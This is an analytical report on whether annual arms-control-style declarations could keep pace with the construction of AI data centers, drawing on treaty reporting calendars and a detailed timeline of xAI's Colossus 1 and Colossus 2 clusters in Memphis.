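# Fast AI data-center construction as a test of annual declarations

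## Declarations, reporting dates and how AI computing capacity is counted

In arms control, a declaration is a formal statement in which a state or company lists the facilities, equipment or activities that an agreement covers. States declare chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention and nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), often once a year. Researchers studying possible agreements on AI have suggested similar declarations for AI data centers, which are buildings or groups of buildings that hold the specialized chips companies use to train and run AI models.

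Yearly declarations may suit AI data centers badly because the largest ones grow so fast. In mid-2024, the leading sites had the computing capacity of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which announced a public database of large AI data centers. Epoch AI now puts the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s. A list made one spring could be badly outdated by the next winter. How badly depends on the dates in the schedule and on how quickly companies build.

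No AI treaty with annual declarations exists, so a company that opened a cluster between two treaty-style reporting dates in 2025 broke no treaty rule. Comparing data-center construction from 2024 to 2026 with the reporting calendars of older treaties therefore tests a design that nobody has adopted. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat such agreements as a future possibility and note that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies for checking compliance. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools. One was a hardware inventory report, an itemized list of the equipment in a data center. Krawec rated its feasibility as low because a central body would first need the power to demand it.

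### What a declaration is for

Arms control relies on lists of declared facilities because they set a baseline, even though a state that wants to hide a facility will leave it off. Once a state has formally declared all its facilities of a certain kind, an inspector who finds another one has found a violation and does not have to prove what went on inside. Without the list, finding the building would not by itself show a violation.

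Inspections under the chemical treaty work from this baseline. At plant sites that handle certain listed chemicals, inspectors compare actual production with the declared amounts and take samples to check for undeclared chemicals, under rules in the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. The IAEA explains that its own checks concentrated on what states declared until the discovery of Iraq's clandestine weapons program showed that this was not enough. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force the whole time. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for supplementary agreements with individual states. The protocol gives inspectors access to nuclear sites, normally at 24 hours' notice, "to assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities",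 according to the text in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

Baker and colleagues divide the AI problem the same way. Verifiers would have to check that declared large-scale uses of computing obey the rules and that there are no undeclared ones, which includes ruling out hidden data centers. They use "large-scale" to mean thousands of AI chips running for multiple months. Work of that length could easily start and finish between two annual declarations.

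The baseline only helps with facilities that should already be on it. Suppose inspectors learn in September of a large cluster that is missing from the spring list. If it started up in February, its owner may be following the rules and will list it next spring. If it started up the previous autumn, somebody has concealed it. The two cases can look identical from outside. Undeclared capacity, meaning computing capacity in operation that the latest filed declaration does not yet show, includes both. The more lawful undeclared capacity there is, the weaker an unlisted cluster is as evidence of concealment.

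Some declarations are not used for inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification regime, as Shearer, Potter and colleagues note in *BWC confidence-building measures*. Its member states exchange yearly reports on laboratories, biodefense programs and disease outbreaks. *Confidence Building Measures*, by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, gives the aim of the exchange as reducing doubts and suspicions.

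### Reporting dates in existing agreements

Suppose an AI agreement used the calendar of the chemical treaty. Its first declaration would describe the situation on 31 December 2025, the *reference date*, and would be due on 31 March 2026. The 90 days in between are the *filing delay*. The next declaration would describe the situation on 31 December 2026, so the *reporting interval* is twelve months. An owner who starts up a cluster on 20 December 2025 must declare it within 101 days. If the cluster starts up on 15 January 2026 instead, just after the reference date, the owner can wait until 31 March 2027, 440 days later, and still comply with the agreement.

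Under the chemical treaty, states must make two yearly declarations about Schedule 2, one of its lists of toxic chemicals and their ingredients. They must declare past activities within 90 days of the end of the calendar year, and anticipated activities at least 60 days before the year begins. A separate short-notice rule covers anything they add to their plans afterwards. The *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, 2025) gives the deadlines as 31 March 2025 for activities during 2024 and 1 November 2024 for plans for 2025. By the end of May, 83 states had declared activities for 2024. Of these, 69 had filed at least part of their declaration on time, 10 were up to 30 days late and 4 were later still. About one in six of these states therefore took longer to file than the treaty allows, although it has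 been in force since 1997.

Under the Additional Protocol, a state makes its first declaration within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force. After that, it sends an update for each calendar year by 15 May of the following year, which is 135 days after the year ends, or 136 in a leap year. The update includes a description of every building on each nuclear site. States report exports of specified equipment and non-nuclear material every quarter, within 60 days of the quarter's end. A state that exports a listed item on 1 January must therefore report it by 30 May of the same year. But if it finishes a new building on a nuclear site on 1 January, the update is not due until 15 May of the following year, more than sixteen months later. Krawec describes a voluntary scheme under which some information may reach the IAEA quarterly or even monthly.

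Reports under the Biological Weapons Convention are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. For example, data for 2023 were due on 15 April 2024, according to UNODA's *How to submit*. The deadline is soft, and the guidance says that a late report is much better than none.

The European Union already collects yearly figures from data centers, though for energy policy rather than arms control. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators report by 15 May on the preceding calendar year if the computing equipment in their data center has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, about one 2,500th of the figure for Colossus 2. They state the year and month the data center began operating. The Commission and the member states concerned keep the figures for individual sites confidential, and the public sees only national and EU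 totals.

Under the EU rules, if a site's installed power demand changed during the year, the operator reports a weighted average. If the weights are days, a site with 100 megawatts of equipment until the end of June and 200 megawatts from July onward would report about 150, although it had 200 megawatts on 31 December. An average is sensible for energy statistics, but in a register of AI clusters it would conceal that the site's installed power had doubled. An AI agreement would do better to require a count on a fixed day, much as the IAEA asks nuclear facilities for itemized inventories of their material.

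### Operating capacity and sites under construction

The parties have to decide what to declare as well as when. The main choice is between capacity that already operates and sites still under construction.

A hall is operational when it has the power, cooling and installed chips to begin computing. If the parties declare only operating capacity, inspectors can check each entry by visiting and counting chips, but the declaration gives no warning of a hall that opens a week after the reference date. Declaring sites under construction gives warning, but those entries are harder to check. An inspector can confirm that a building is going up but not which chips will fill it, and plans change.

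The older agreements cover future plans to some extent. The chemical treaty includes declarations of anticipated activities, and under the Additional Protocol states declare general ten-year plans for the nuclear fuel cycle once their national authorities have approved them. The IAEA's safeguards document of the 1960s, also in the NPT Briefing Book, allowed the agency to ask when particular construction stages would be reached, if its agreement with the state provided for this.

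The EU may allow, but not require, operators to report on unfinished data centers. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes a draft regulation of July 2026 that keeps the duty to report for sites above 500 kilowatts and makes participation voluntary for data centers at the design stage or under construction. EU governments and the European Parliament had not yet approved the draft when Linklaters described it. Under the March 2026 version, operators of unfinished data centers would report the figures they expected after two calendar years of operation, according to the law firm Philip Lee. Both versions exempt data centers that support defense and civil protection. An AI agreement with the same exemption would leave out some of the sites that rival states would most want to know about.

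Even a compulsory list of construction sites gives little warning if it comes only once a year. Epoch AI found that the sites it tracked took, or would take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power capacity. A site that took 3.6 years would appear as unfinished in at least three yearly declarations. A one-year build that began in mid-January would appear as unfinished in only one. That declaration would describe the site as of 31 December but would not be due until the following spring, when the site would already be running. If a project began in January and opened its first hall in the autumn, no declaration would list it as purely under construction, because part of it would be open by 31 December.

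### Chips, H100-equivalents and megawatts

Counting chips is the simplest way to measure a cluster, but chips differ widely. Google designs its own processors, called TPUs, and Amazon has its Trainium chips, while Meta, Microsoft and xAI mainly buy from Nvidia. To compare sites, Epoch AI converts their computing capacity into H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. The conversion uses Epoch AI's estimate of how many 8-bit operations (arithmetic on numbers stored at low precision) the hardware can perform per second. H100-equivalents therefore measure what the hardware could do at full speed, regardless of how its owner uses it.

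The other common measure is power, counted as either IT power or total facility power. IT power is the electrical power available to the computing hardware, including the network and storage. Total facility power adds cooling, lighting and other overhead. Epoch typically puts total facility power at about 1.3 times IT power, and overhead across its database ranges from 20 to 50 percent. One sample entry has 206 megawatts of IT power and 288 megawatts in total. At the typical ratio, a "one-gigawatt data center" may have only about 770 megawatts for its computers, so an agreement that didn't specify which figure to use could lead to errors as large as the difference. Electricity bills can't replace either figure because average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

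Megawatts also do not translate directly into computing capacity. The last column below shows the ratio between computing capacity and power, based on Epoch AI's current figures for the five sites with the most IT power.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
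| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Amazon's New Carlisle site has about a quarter more power than Abilene but about a fifth less computing capacity. The likely reason is that Amazon fills its sites with Trainium chips.

The ratio of computing capacity to power also changes over time, because newer chips generally perform more operations per watt. In *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI estimates that the Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power, or about 840 per megawatt. For the third quarter of 2028, it projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts, or about 2,290 per megawatt. Power would rise by two thirds while computing capacity more than quadrupled. The extra 158 megawatts alone could hardly support the extra 705,000 H100-equivalents, so the projection seems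 to assume that newer chips will also replace older ones in existing halls. A declaration listing the type and number of chips would reveal such an upgrade, most of which would not show up in a declaration of megawatts alone.

The parties would also need a rule for what counts as one data center. Epoch treats a campus as one entry, grouping nearby buildings (usually less than 10 kilometers apart) that share a hardware owner or facility operator. The EU rules require a separate report from the operator of each data center on a campus. If an agreement applied only above a certain size, the EU's way of counting could let a company stay below the threshold by dividing a campus among several operators.

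### The stages of construction

A new data center usually goes through the same sequence of stages. The developer acquires and clears a *site*. Builders put up the *shell*, meaning the structure, walls and roof. Workers then install *power and cooling*, which includes electrical equipment and the chillers or cooling towers that release the chips' heat outdoors. Next, technicians install the *racks*, the cabinets that hold the chips, and connect them by network cable. The work inside the finished shell, from power and cooling to racks and network, is called *fit-out*. *First operation* is when the first group of chips begins to compute.

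The largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At most of them, different parts of the site reach each stage at different times. A sample note in Epoch AI's database describes a campus where the fourth building's completion date, given in a regulatory filing, had passed, light construction continued on the fifth, and the sixth still had no chillers. Such a campus has no single opening day, so its declared capacity would depend on how many halls were running on the reference date. A company that moves into an existing building can skip the first two stages and start with fit-out.

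## Colossus 1: an empty factory becomes a 100,000-chip cluster

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this in Memphis in 2024. It leased an empty factory where Electrolux had once made household appliances, and within months it was running a cluster of Nvidia H100 chips there to train the models behind its chatbot, Grok. xAI named the cluster Colossus. It now goes by Colossus 1, because xAI has since built the larger Colossus 2 nearby. In the records of Epoch AI, Colossus 1 was the largest AI data center from 2 September 2024 until June 2025.

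### From factory to cluster

According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, construction began on 24 April 2024 with a new road on the site. The public learned of the project six weeks later, on 5 June, when the Greater Memphis Chamber announced in *Velocity Meets Potency* (2024) that xAI would put "the World's largest supercomputer" in a former factory. The plan still needed approval from local authorities and from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region's electricity.

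xAI had probably settled on Memphis well before June. The Chamber wrote that its staff had won the company over with "less than three weeks" of fast work, and that further time had passed between those weeks and the announcement. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*, puts the choice of site in June, but that is when the news came out.

The first chips were running by late July, when Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk powers new 'World's Fastest AI Data Center'* (2024) described the cluster as recently online. Epoch AI estimates that it had 25,000 H100-equivalents on 11 August and 100,000 on 2 September. That day, Musk posted that his team had brought the 100,000-chip cluster online over the Labor Day weekend and that "from start to finish, it was done in 122 days."

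### What the 122 days measure

Musk did not say when the 122 days began. Counting back from 2 September gives 3 May, nine days after the road appeared and 33 days before the public announcement. In October, Nvidia (2024) repeated the figure and applied it to both the computer and "the supporting facility", which could suggest that the companies put up a building in four months. They reused an existing factory shell. The prospectus for the stock-market listing of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attributes the 122 days to that reuse, according to the summary in *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1* (ekavc, 2026).

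The end date of the count is uncertain too. Semafor's *Musk's new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone* (2024), citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, reports that xAI first ran all 100,000 chips at the same time in the week of 23 September, three weeks after Musk's post.

| Counted from | Counted to | Days | What the count measures |
|---|---|---:|---|
| About 3 May, xAI's implied start | 2 September, Musk's announcement | 122 | Converting the factory and installing the chips |
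| 24 April, new road on the site | 2 September | 131 | The same work, from Epoch AI's first sign of construction |
| 5 June, public announcement | 2 September | 89 | The public's advance warning |
| 24 April | Week of 23 September, all chips running together | 152–156 | Conversion up to full simultaneous use |
| First rack, probably by early July | Start of training, probably July | 19 | Installing enough racks to begin training |

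The 19-day figure comes from Nvidia, which counted from the first rack's arrival on the floor to the start of training but gave no calendar dates. If Nvidia meant the training that was under way by late July, the first rack had arrived by about 4 July. A later Tom's Hardware article, *Elon Musk's massive AI data center gets unlocked*, says that xAI set up the supercomputer in only 19 days, which overstates Nvidia's claim. In late July the site had enough electricity for about 32,000 chips, so at most a third of the cluster could have been computing when the 19 days ended.

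For a company converting an existing building into a similar cluster, 122 days is a fair estimate. A project that starts on bare ground would take longer. The time between the arrival of chips and the start of computing was much shorter, at under three weeks.

### Why the work went so fast

The factory already had cooling equipment and utility connections that xAI could use. According to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024), the main building covers 785,000 square feet and came with air conditioning, a cooling tower and heavy electrical feeds. A 16-inch gas main and a 20-inch water main also served the site, according to *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024), a set of public-meeting slides from the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW). The water main had two million gallons a day of spare capacity, about twice what xAI expected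 to need for cooling.

Electricity was the exception, because Electrolux's old substation could supply only 8 megawatts immediately and data centers of this size typically wait years for a grid connection. xAI brought in trailer-mounted turbines and ran them on gas from the main. The turbines began to arrive in June, before the chips. Without them, the finished hall would have had enough power for only a few thousand of its chips.

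When thousands of chips start and stop work together, their demand for power jumps and drops within milliseconds. Musk spoke of swings of 10 to 20 megawatts. Kennedy (2024), in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, reports that the team put Tesla Megapacks, container-sized batteries, between the power supply and the computers to absorb these swings. The batteries steadied the supply but did not add to it. Kennedy toured the site with Musk's approval, and the server maker Supermicro paid for the coverage, so his praise for the equipment deserves some caution. However, his description of the layout is the most detailed available.

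xAI built the cluster by repeating one standard unit, the rack. A Supermicro rack holds eight servers with eight chips each, plus its own pumps and heat exchanger for liquid cooling. Eight racks form a group of 512 chips. At 64 chips per rack, the whole cluster needed about 1,560 racks, spread over four halls of 25,000 chips each. Lockwood, a researcher who keeps notes on large computing clusters, writes that Dell supplied about half of the racks. Two suppliers could therefore deliver at once, and crews could fit out one hall while chips in another were already computing. Kennedy, who saw workers moving huge power cables into place during the build, credits the speed to a surge of specialists from different companies working side by side.

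xAI did not wait for paperwork either. It installed racks while TVA was still reviewing its request for power. Nor did it have to wait for all of its chips. They were scarce in 2024, but Hetzner reports that xAI helped itself to some that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company.

Another company could copy most of this. It could buy standard racks, rent turbines and find another empty factory. It would have more difficulty getting a stock of chips from a sister company or finding a building with this much gas and water already connected.

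### Was there enough power for all the chips?

In late July, Dylan Patel, who heads the research firm SemiAnalysis, worked out the cluster's power supply from satellite images. Tom's Hardware reported that he first thought the cluster could not be running, because the grid supplied enough power for only about 4,000 chips. He then spotted 14 mobile generators of 2.5 megawatts each. Together with 8 megawatts from the grid, they provided 43 megawatts, enough for about 32,000 chips if xAI limited the chips' power use. All 100,000 chips would need about 155 megawatts.

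MLGW then added circuit breakers to the old substation and raised its capacity to 50 megawatts, with a target date of 1 August. By 26 August, environmental groups had counted at least 18 turbines with a combined capacity of about 100 megawatts. They reported this to the county in Memphis Community Against Pollution's *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024). A week before Musk's announcement, the grid and turbines together could therefore supply about 150 megawatts.

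That was close to Patel's 155 megawatts but left no margin. It was well below the total of about 180 megawatts implied by Epoch AI's figures, which are 139 megawatts of IT power for 100,000 chips plus its typical allowance for cooling and other overhead. The estimates are rough, since the groups took the size of the smaller turbines from press reports, and three more turbines on the site were not running. Still, they fit Semafor's account. On 2 September xAI had probably installed 100,000 chips and could run most of them, but it may have needed three more weeks to run them all together. Lockwood also reports a rumor that xAI had not designed the four halls to work as a single system.

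TVA's board did not approve the request for 150 megawatts until November, according to Louisville Public Media's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024). In return, xAI promised to install batteries and to show that it could cut its demand within 30 minutes of a request. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer gets 150MW power boost* credits this approval with letting all 100,000 chips run at once. That claim is hard to reconcile with Semafor's report. Also, MLGW was still working to deliver the first 150 megawatts in January 2025, and xAI was still using generators, according to Mathews's *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk's lofty* (2025). The site was receiving all 150 megawatts by 5 May, according to MLGW's *xAI Update* (2025). If all the chips did run together in September 2024, they ran mainly on gas turbines.

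### What outsiders could see in 2024

xAI and its partners kept the project quiet. Utility officials signed nondisclosure agreements, and members of the city council told reporters that they learned of the plan on the day of the announcement or the night before. The Chamber refused to name the site, citing "global security concerns". Reporters were already guessing the Electrolux plant that day, according to Local Memphis' *'True,' says Elon Musk* (2024).

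The cluster's size became public through its electricity demand. MLGW's chief executive told the city council that xAI could draw up to 150 megawatts at peak and that the utility would upgrade the old substation by 1 August, the local station WREG reported. On 29 July, environmental groups objected to the 150-megawatt request in a letter to TVA, *Memphis community opposition to TVA and MLGW request* (Memphis Community Against Pollution, 2024). Three days later, MLGW's general counsel answered their criticism in a letter to the TVA board (Sink, 2024).

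Air permits, which often reveal a large industrial project early, were missing. On 1 August, the county answered a records request from the environmental groups' lawyers, saying it had no construction or operating applications for the address. The county health department held that it could regulate gas generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. The groups disagreed and argued that at least the four largest turbines needed a permit before installation.

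| Date in 2024 | Public trace | Days before 2 September |
|---|---|---:|
| 24 April | New road on the site | 131 |
| 5 June | Announcement, without the location | 89 |
| During June | First gas turbines beside the factory | 64–93 |
| 23 July | Patel's count of 14 generators on satellite images | 41 |
| 30 July at the latest | Utility chief's figures for the city council | At least 34 |
| 29 July | Objection to the 150-megawatt request | 35 |
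| 1 August | MLGW's letter to TVA; county finds no permit applications | 32 |
| 10 August | MLGW's slides on power, gas and water | 23 |
| 26 August | Count of at least 18 turbines | 7 |

The warning was much shorter for the first chips than for the full cluster. The announcement came about seven weeks before the late-July reports that the cluster was running. The generator count, the letters and the slides came after chips had started computing. The road was the earliest sign, but in April a road beside an old factory would have meant little to anyone. Epoch AI published its database only in 2025 and could interpret the road in hindsight.

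None of these traces gave the number of chips installed, so observers could only estimate it from the power. A request for 150 megawatts suggested roughly 100,000 H100s, which turned out to be right.

### From 100,000 to 276,000

xAI says that it doubled the cluster to about 200,000 chips in 92 more days, a claim repeated in Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. The dates in the Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis* match it exactly, with 100,000 chips on 3 September 2024 and 200,000 on 4 December. Epoch AI instead dates 200,000 H100-equivalents to 17 February 2025, which is 168 days after Musk's announcement.

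Reports from that period disagree on the number of chips. On 4 December, WREG wrote that 100,000 chips powered the computer. Eight days later, Daily Memphian's *The xAI supercomputer needs power. Some worry what that could mean* (2024) gave the current number as 200,000. In January, Mathews still gave it as 100,000.

The two dates may describe different things, since xAI could have had 200,000 chips in the building in December without being able to run them. Epoch AI estimates that the chips would need 278 megawatts of IT power, before cooling, and the new grid connection was still unfinished in January. Without it, turbines would have had to supply well over 200 megawatts, about twice the capacity that the environmental groups had counted in August. The supply had grown by March 2025, when there were 35 turbines on the site, according to the NAACP's *Elon Musk's xAI threatened with lawsuit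 over air pollution*.

Epoch AI's date is also inexact. It is based on Musk's statements and on a report xAI made that day of jobs running on more than 150,000 chips, but xAI may have reached that level earlier. The doubling in operating capacity therefore took between 92 and 168 days, and the longer figure has better support. The difference would matter for a declaration because 31 December falls between the two dates.

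By 22 July 2025, xAI had added 30,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which raised the number of chips by 15 percent but computing capacity by 38 percent, to 276,000 H100-equivalents. In September, Epoch AI lowered its estimate to 209,000 because xAI had removed some of its chillers while it was adding cooling towers. Epoch restored the higher figure from 7 November, when it expected a third substation to be supplying the building. The lower estimate reflects what the site could power and cool, and does not mean that xAI removed chips.

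In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1 and put its size at more than 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts. The chip counts in earlier reports total 230,000, which Epoch AI considers roughly consistent with Anthropic's figure. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the site.

| Date | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) | Event |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 24 April 2024 | 0 | 0 | Construction starts |
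| 11 August 2024 | 25,000 | 35 | Part of the cluster in operation |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 | 139 | Musk announces 100,000 H100s online |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 | 278 | 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s online |
| 22 July 2025 | 276,000 | 340 | xAI adds 30,000 B200s |
| 17 September 2025 | 209,000 | 268 | Some chillers gone, cooling towers going in |
| 7 November 2025 | 276,000 | 340 | Third substation expected to supply power |
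| 15 June 2026 | 276,000 | 340 | No major change since February |

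## Colossus 2: a million H100-equivalents in under sixteen months

xAI was still expanding its first Memphis cluster when it started on a second. On 7 March 2025 it bought a warehouse of a million square feet and about 100 acres beside it, as Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou report in *xAI's Colossus 2* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), land clearing next to the building had begun by 28 February, a week before the purchase. By 15 June 2026, 472 days later, the site had an estimated 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, about four times as many as Colossus 1.

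| Date of observation | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) | Days since previous row | State of the site |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 28 February 2025 | 0 | 0 | – | Land clearing begins |
| 8 September 2025 | No estimate | No estimate | 192 | 121 chillers in place, turbines not fully connected |
| 19 October 2025 | 278,000 | 239 | 41 | First cluster in operation |
| 13 January 2026 | 278,000 | 239 | 86 | New cooling array almost complete |
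| 6 April 2026 | 556,000 | 490 | 83 | Second cluster in operation |
| 15 June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 | 70 | Third building's roof half complete |
| 28 October 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 135 | Three buildings in operation |

Between April and June 2026 the site doubled within 70 days. The increase alone was about twice the capacity of Colossus 1.

The October row comes from Winer (2026), *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*, which also adds up the power of the known AI data centers in the European Union. Together they should have 1,074 megawatts by the end of 2026. Colossus 2 already has more than that, so a register that left it out would miss more AI power than the EU is known to have.

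### How Epoch AI reached these figures

Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate how many chips the site could cool and power. It then matched the images to chip counts in the prospectus that SpaceX published in spring 2026, after buying xAI that February.

Images alone were enough to estimate the first cluster's size closely. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 chillers on 22 August 2025, close to Epoch AI's count of 121 in September. They estimated the cooling capacity at roughly 200 megawatts, enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus of June 2026, the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts of "compute power".

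In April 2026, Epoch AI saw a new array of large cooling fans running and took this as the sign of SpaceX's second cluster, which has 110,000 of the newer GB300 chips and 220 megawatts of power.

The June figure relies more on the company's own statements. SpaceX had written that its next phase would add at least 220,000 GB300s and over 400 megawatts. Epoch AI calculated that the cooling equipment in place in June could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900, both below the published estimate of 946 megawatts. That estimate appears to be SpaceX's total for the three phases, 830 megawatts, plus the 14 percent that Epoch AI also added to the earlier figures, presumably for network and storage equipment.

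Even so, the June estimate may be too low. It corresponds to 440,000 chips, whereas Wccftech put the number at over 550,000 that month. The additional 110,000 chips would have as much computing capacity as all of Colossus 1.

When an image first shows finished equipment, workers could have completed it at any time since the previous image, so the second cluster's cooling may have been ready up to 83 days before 6 April. Publication adds a further delay. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind Amazon's New Carlisle site, although the image that raised the estimate to 1,246 megawatts was already nine days old.

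Images of cooling equipment also can't show when the chips arrived. SpaceX publishes a figure that helps, called nameplate compute draw. It is the number of chips installed in all its data centers multiplied by the power each chip draws, whether or not the chips are running. In its original prospectus, SpaceX gave 0.8 gigawatts for the end of 2025. Colossus 1 accounts for about 0.3 of that, which leaves about 0.5 for Colossus 2, roughly enough for both of its first two clusters. Yet Epoch AI counted only one cluster as operating on 13 January. 3DTested, a technology site, reported that month that satellite images showed 350 megawatts of cooling, too little for both clusters at full power.

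A declaration of installed chips on 31 December 2025 would therefore have listed about 220,000 at Colossus 2. A declaration of operating capacity might have listed only half as many. (The same measure stood at 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024, which supports xAI's claim that it had 200,000 chips at Colossus 1 by then.)

By 31 March 2026 the company's total had reached 1.0 gigawatt, more than the combined capacity of Colossus 1 and the first two clusters at Colossus 2. Workers had probably begun installing the next batch before Epoch AI's April observation. So although operating capacity doubled in 70 days, the installation took longer.

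### Why expansion is faster than a first build

SpaceX says it brought the first cluster at Colossus 2 online in 91 days, a month faster than at Colossus 1, and the second in 64 days. It gives no start or end dates for either.

SpaceX's 91 days cannot have begun with the purchase of the warehouse, because they would then have ended on 6 June 2025, when the site had no working power plant. If the cluster came online between the images of 8 September and 19 October, the count began between 9 June and 20 July. Racks were already going in during July, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, so the 91 days probably cover the fit-out. The project took 226 days from the purchase to the October image. SpaceX compares its 91 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on empty land, but xAI started with a finished warehouse.

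The 64-day figure for the second cluster is easier to believe. If the 64 days began when the first cluster came online, they ended by 22 December 2025, which fits the number of chips SpaceX had installed by the end of the year.

By then xAI had the land, a power plant with lines running to the site, and a cooling design it could repeat. In the January image, two more cooling arrays were under construction while the first was almost complete, and in April builders began an array of the same type for the second building. Work was already under way on the next stage each time, so the company did not have to assemble new crews or wait for a new design. It mainly needed more chips, turbines and cooling units.

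The third building also went up quickly. Its roof was only half complete on 15 June 2026, and it was operating by 28 October, 135 days later. Epoch AI assumes that a typical site takes 150 days to go from a *finished* roof to first operation.

An expansion gives outsiders less warning than a new site does, since it may not involve a land purchase or public announcement. A register would already include the site, but with an old chip count. An inspector who found twice the declared number of chips at Colossus 2 in June 2026 would have had no proof of a violation, because the extra chips could have been installed since the last declaration.

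### Gas turbines across the state line

Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but much of its electricity comes from Mississippi. After the protests over the turbines at Colossus 1, the Greater Memphis Chamber announced in May 2025 that the new site would have no turbines in Memphis. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe how xAI instead bought a former Duke Energy power plant just over the border in Southaven. Mississippi regulators soon let xAI run gas turbines there for up to 12 months without a permit. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have chosen the location to get faster approval.

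xAI also saved time by renting turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which had set aside two thirds of its order book, about 1,140 megawatts, for the company. By September 2025, seven 35-megawatt turbines were running in Southaven. Power lines carried the electricity across the state border, and xAI was installing Tesla batteries near the warehouse.

Twelve months without a permit is a long time when Colossus 2 grew to four times the size of its first cluster in 239 days. Mississippi has since issued a permit for 41 turbines totaling 1.2 gigawatts and upheld it after a challenge, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

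Utility records had revealed the size of Colossus 1, but they would have revealed little about the size of Colossus 2. As late as August 2026, the Memphis utility supplied less than 160 megawatts to the two sites together. That month TVA's board approved a request for more than 100 megawatts for Colossus 2. The company generated the rest of the sites' power itself.

The border is between two US states, so a national declaration would cover both sides. A reporting rule based on local permits would require combining records from two states, one of which had no permit on file for the first year.

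### Forecasts for early 2027

On 6 December 2026, Musk quoted a post that gave Epoch AI's figure of 1,246 megawatts and wrote that Colossus 2 "will be ~double that number within ~30 days." Winer points out that Musk gave no calendar date and did not name the buildings that would come online. Taken literally, the forecast means about 2,490 megawatts by 5 January 2027. With a similar mix of chips, that would be close to three million H100-equivalents.

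Musk had posted a more detailed schedule on 25 September, which 卜 reported in Chinese in *马斯克放话：Colossus 2部署的英伟达芯片年底或增加一倍*. He put the site at 550,000 chips and expected 220,000 more to start running the following week, another 220,000 in November and, if things went well, a further 220,000 by the end of December. The total of 1.21 million chips would need about 2,600 megawatts at Epoch AI's ratio, so the December post looks like the same plan with a few more days allowed. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) puts the company's planned total at nearly 1.44 million chips, which matches the schedule once Colossus 1 is included.

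The first step of the schedule seems to have slipped. It would have brought the site to 770,000 chips in early October, but Epoch AI's estimate for 28 October corresponds to only about 580,000. Musk's earlier claims about the site were also far too early. On 17 January 2026 he called Colossus 2 the first gigawatt training cluster and promised 1.5 gigawatts in April, as Teslarati reported.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome |
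|---|---|---|
| Musk: 1.5 GW in April 2026 | January 2026 | 490 MW of IT power on 6 April |
| Epoch AI: 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 1 July 2026 | June 2026 | Reached by 15 June |
| Epoch AI: third building complete by 25 February 2027, 1,531 MW in total | August 2026 | Building in operation by 28 October, 1,246 MW in total |
| Musk: 770,000 chips in early October 2026 | September 2026 | About 580,000 on 28 October, by Epoch AI's estimate |
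| Epoch AI, cited by Winer: 1,776 MW in the first quarter of 2027 | By December 2026 | Open |
| Musk: about 2,490 MW by early January 2027 | December 2026 | Open |

Epoch AI's forecasts have been more accurate than Musk's, and where they missed, the site progressed faster than Epoch predicted. Epoch's latest projection for the first quarter is still about 700 megawatts below Musk's.

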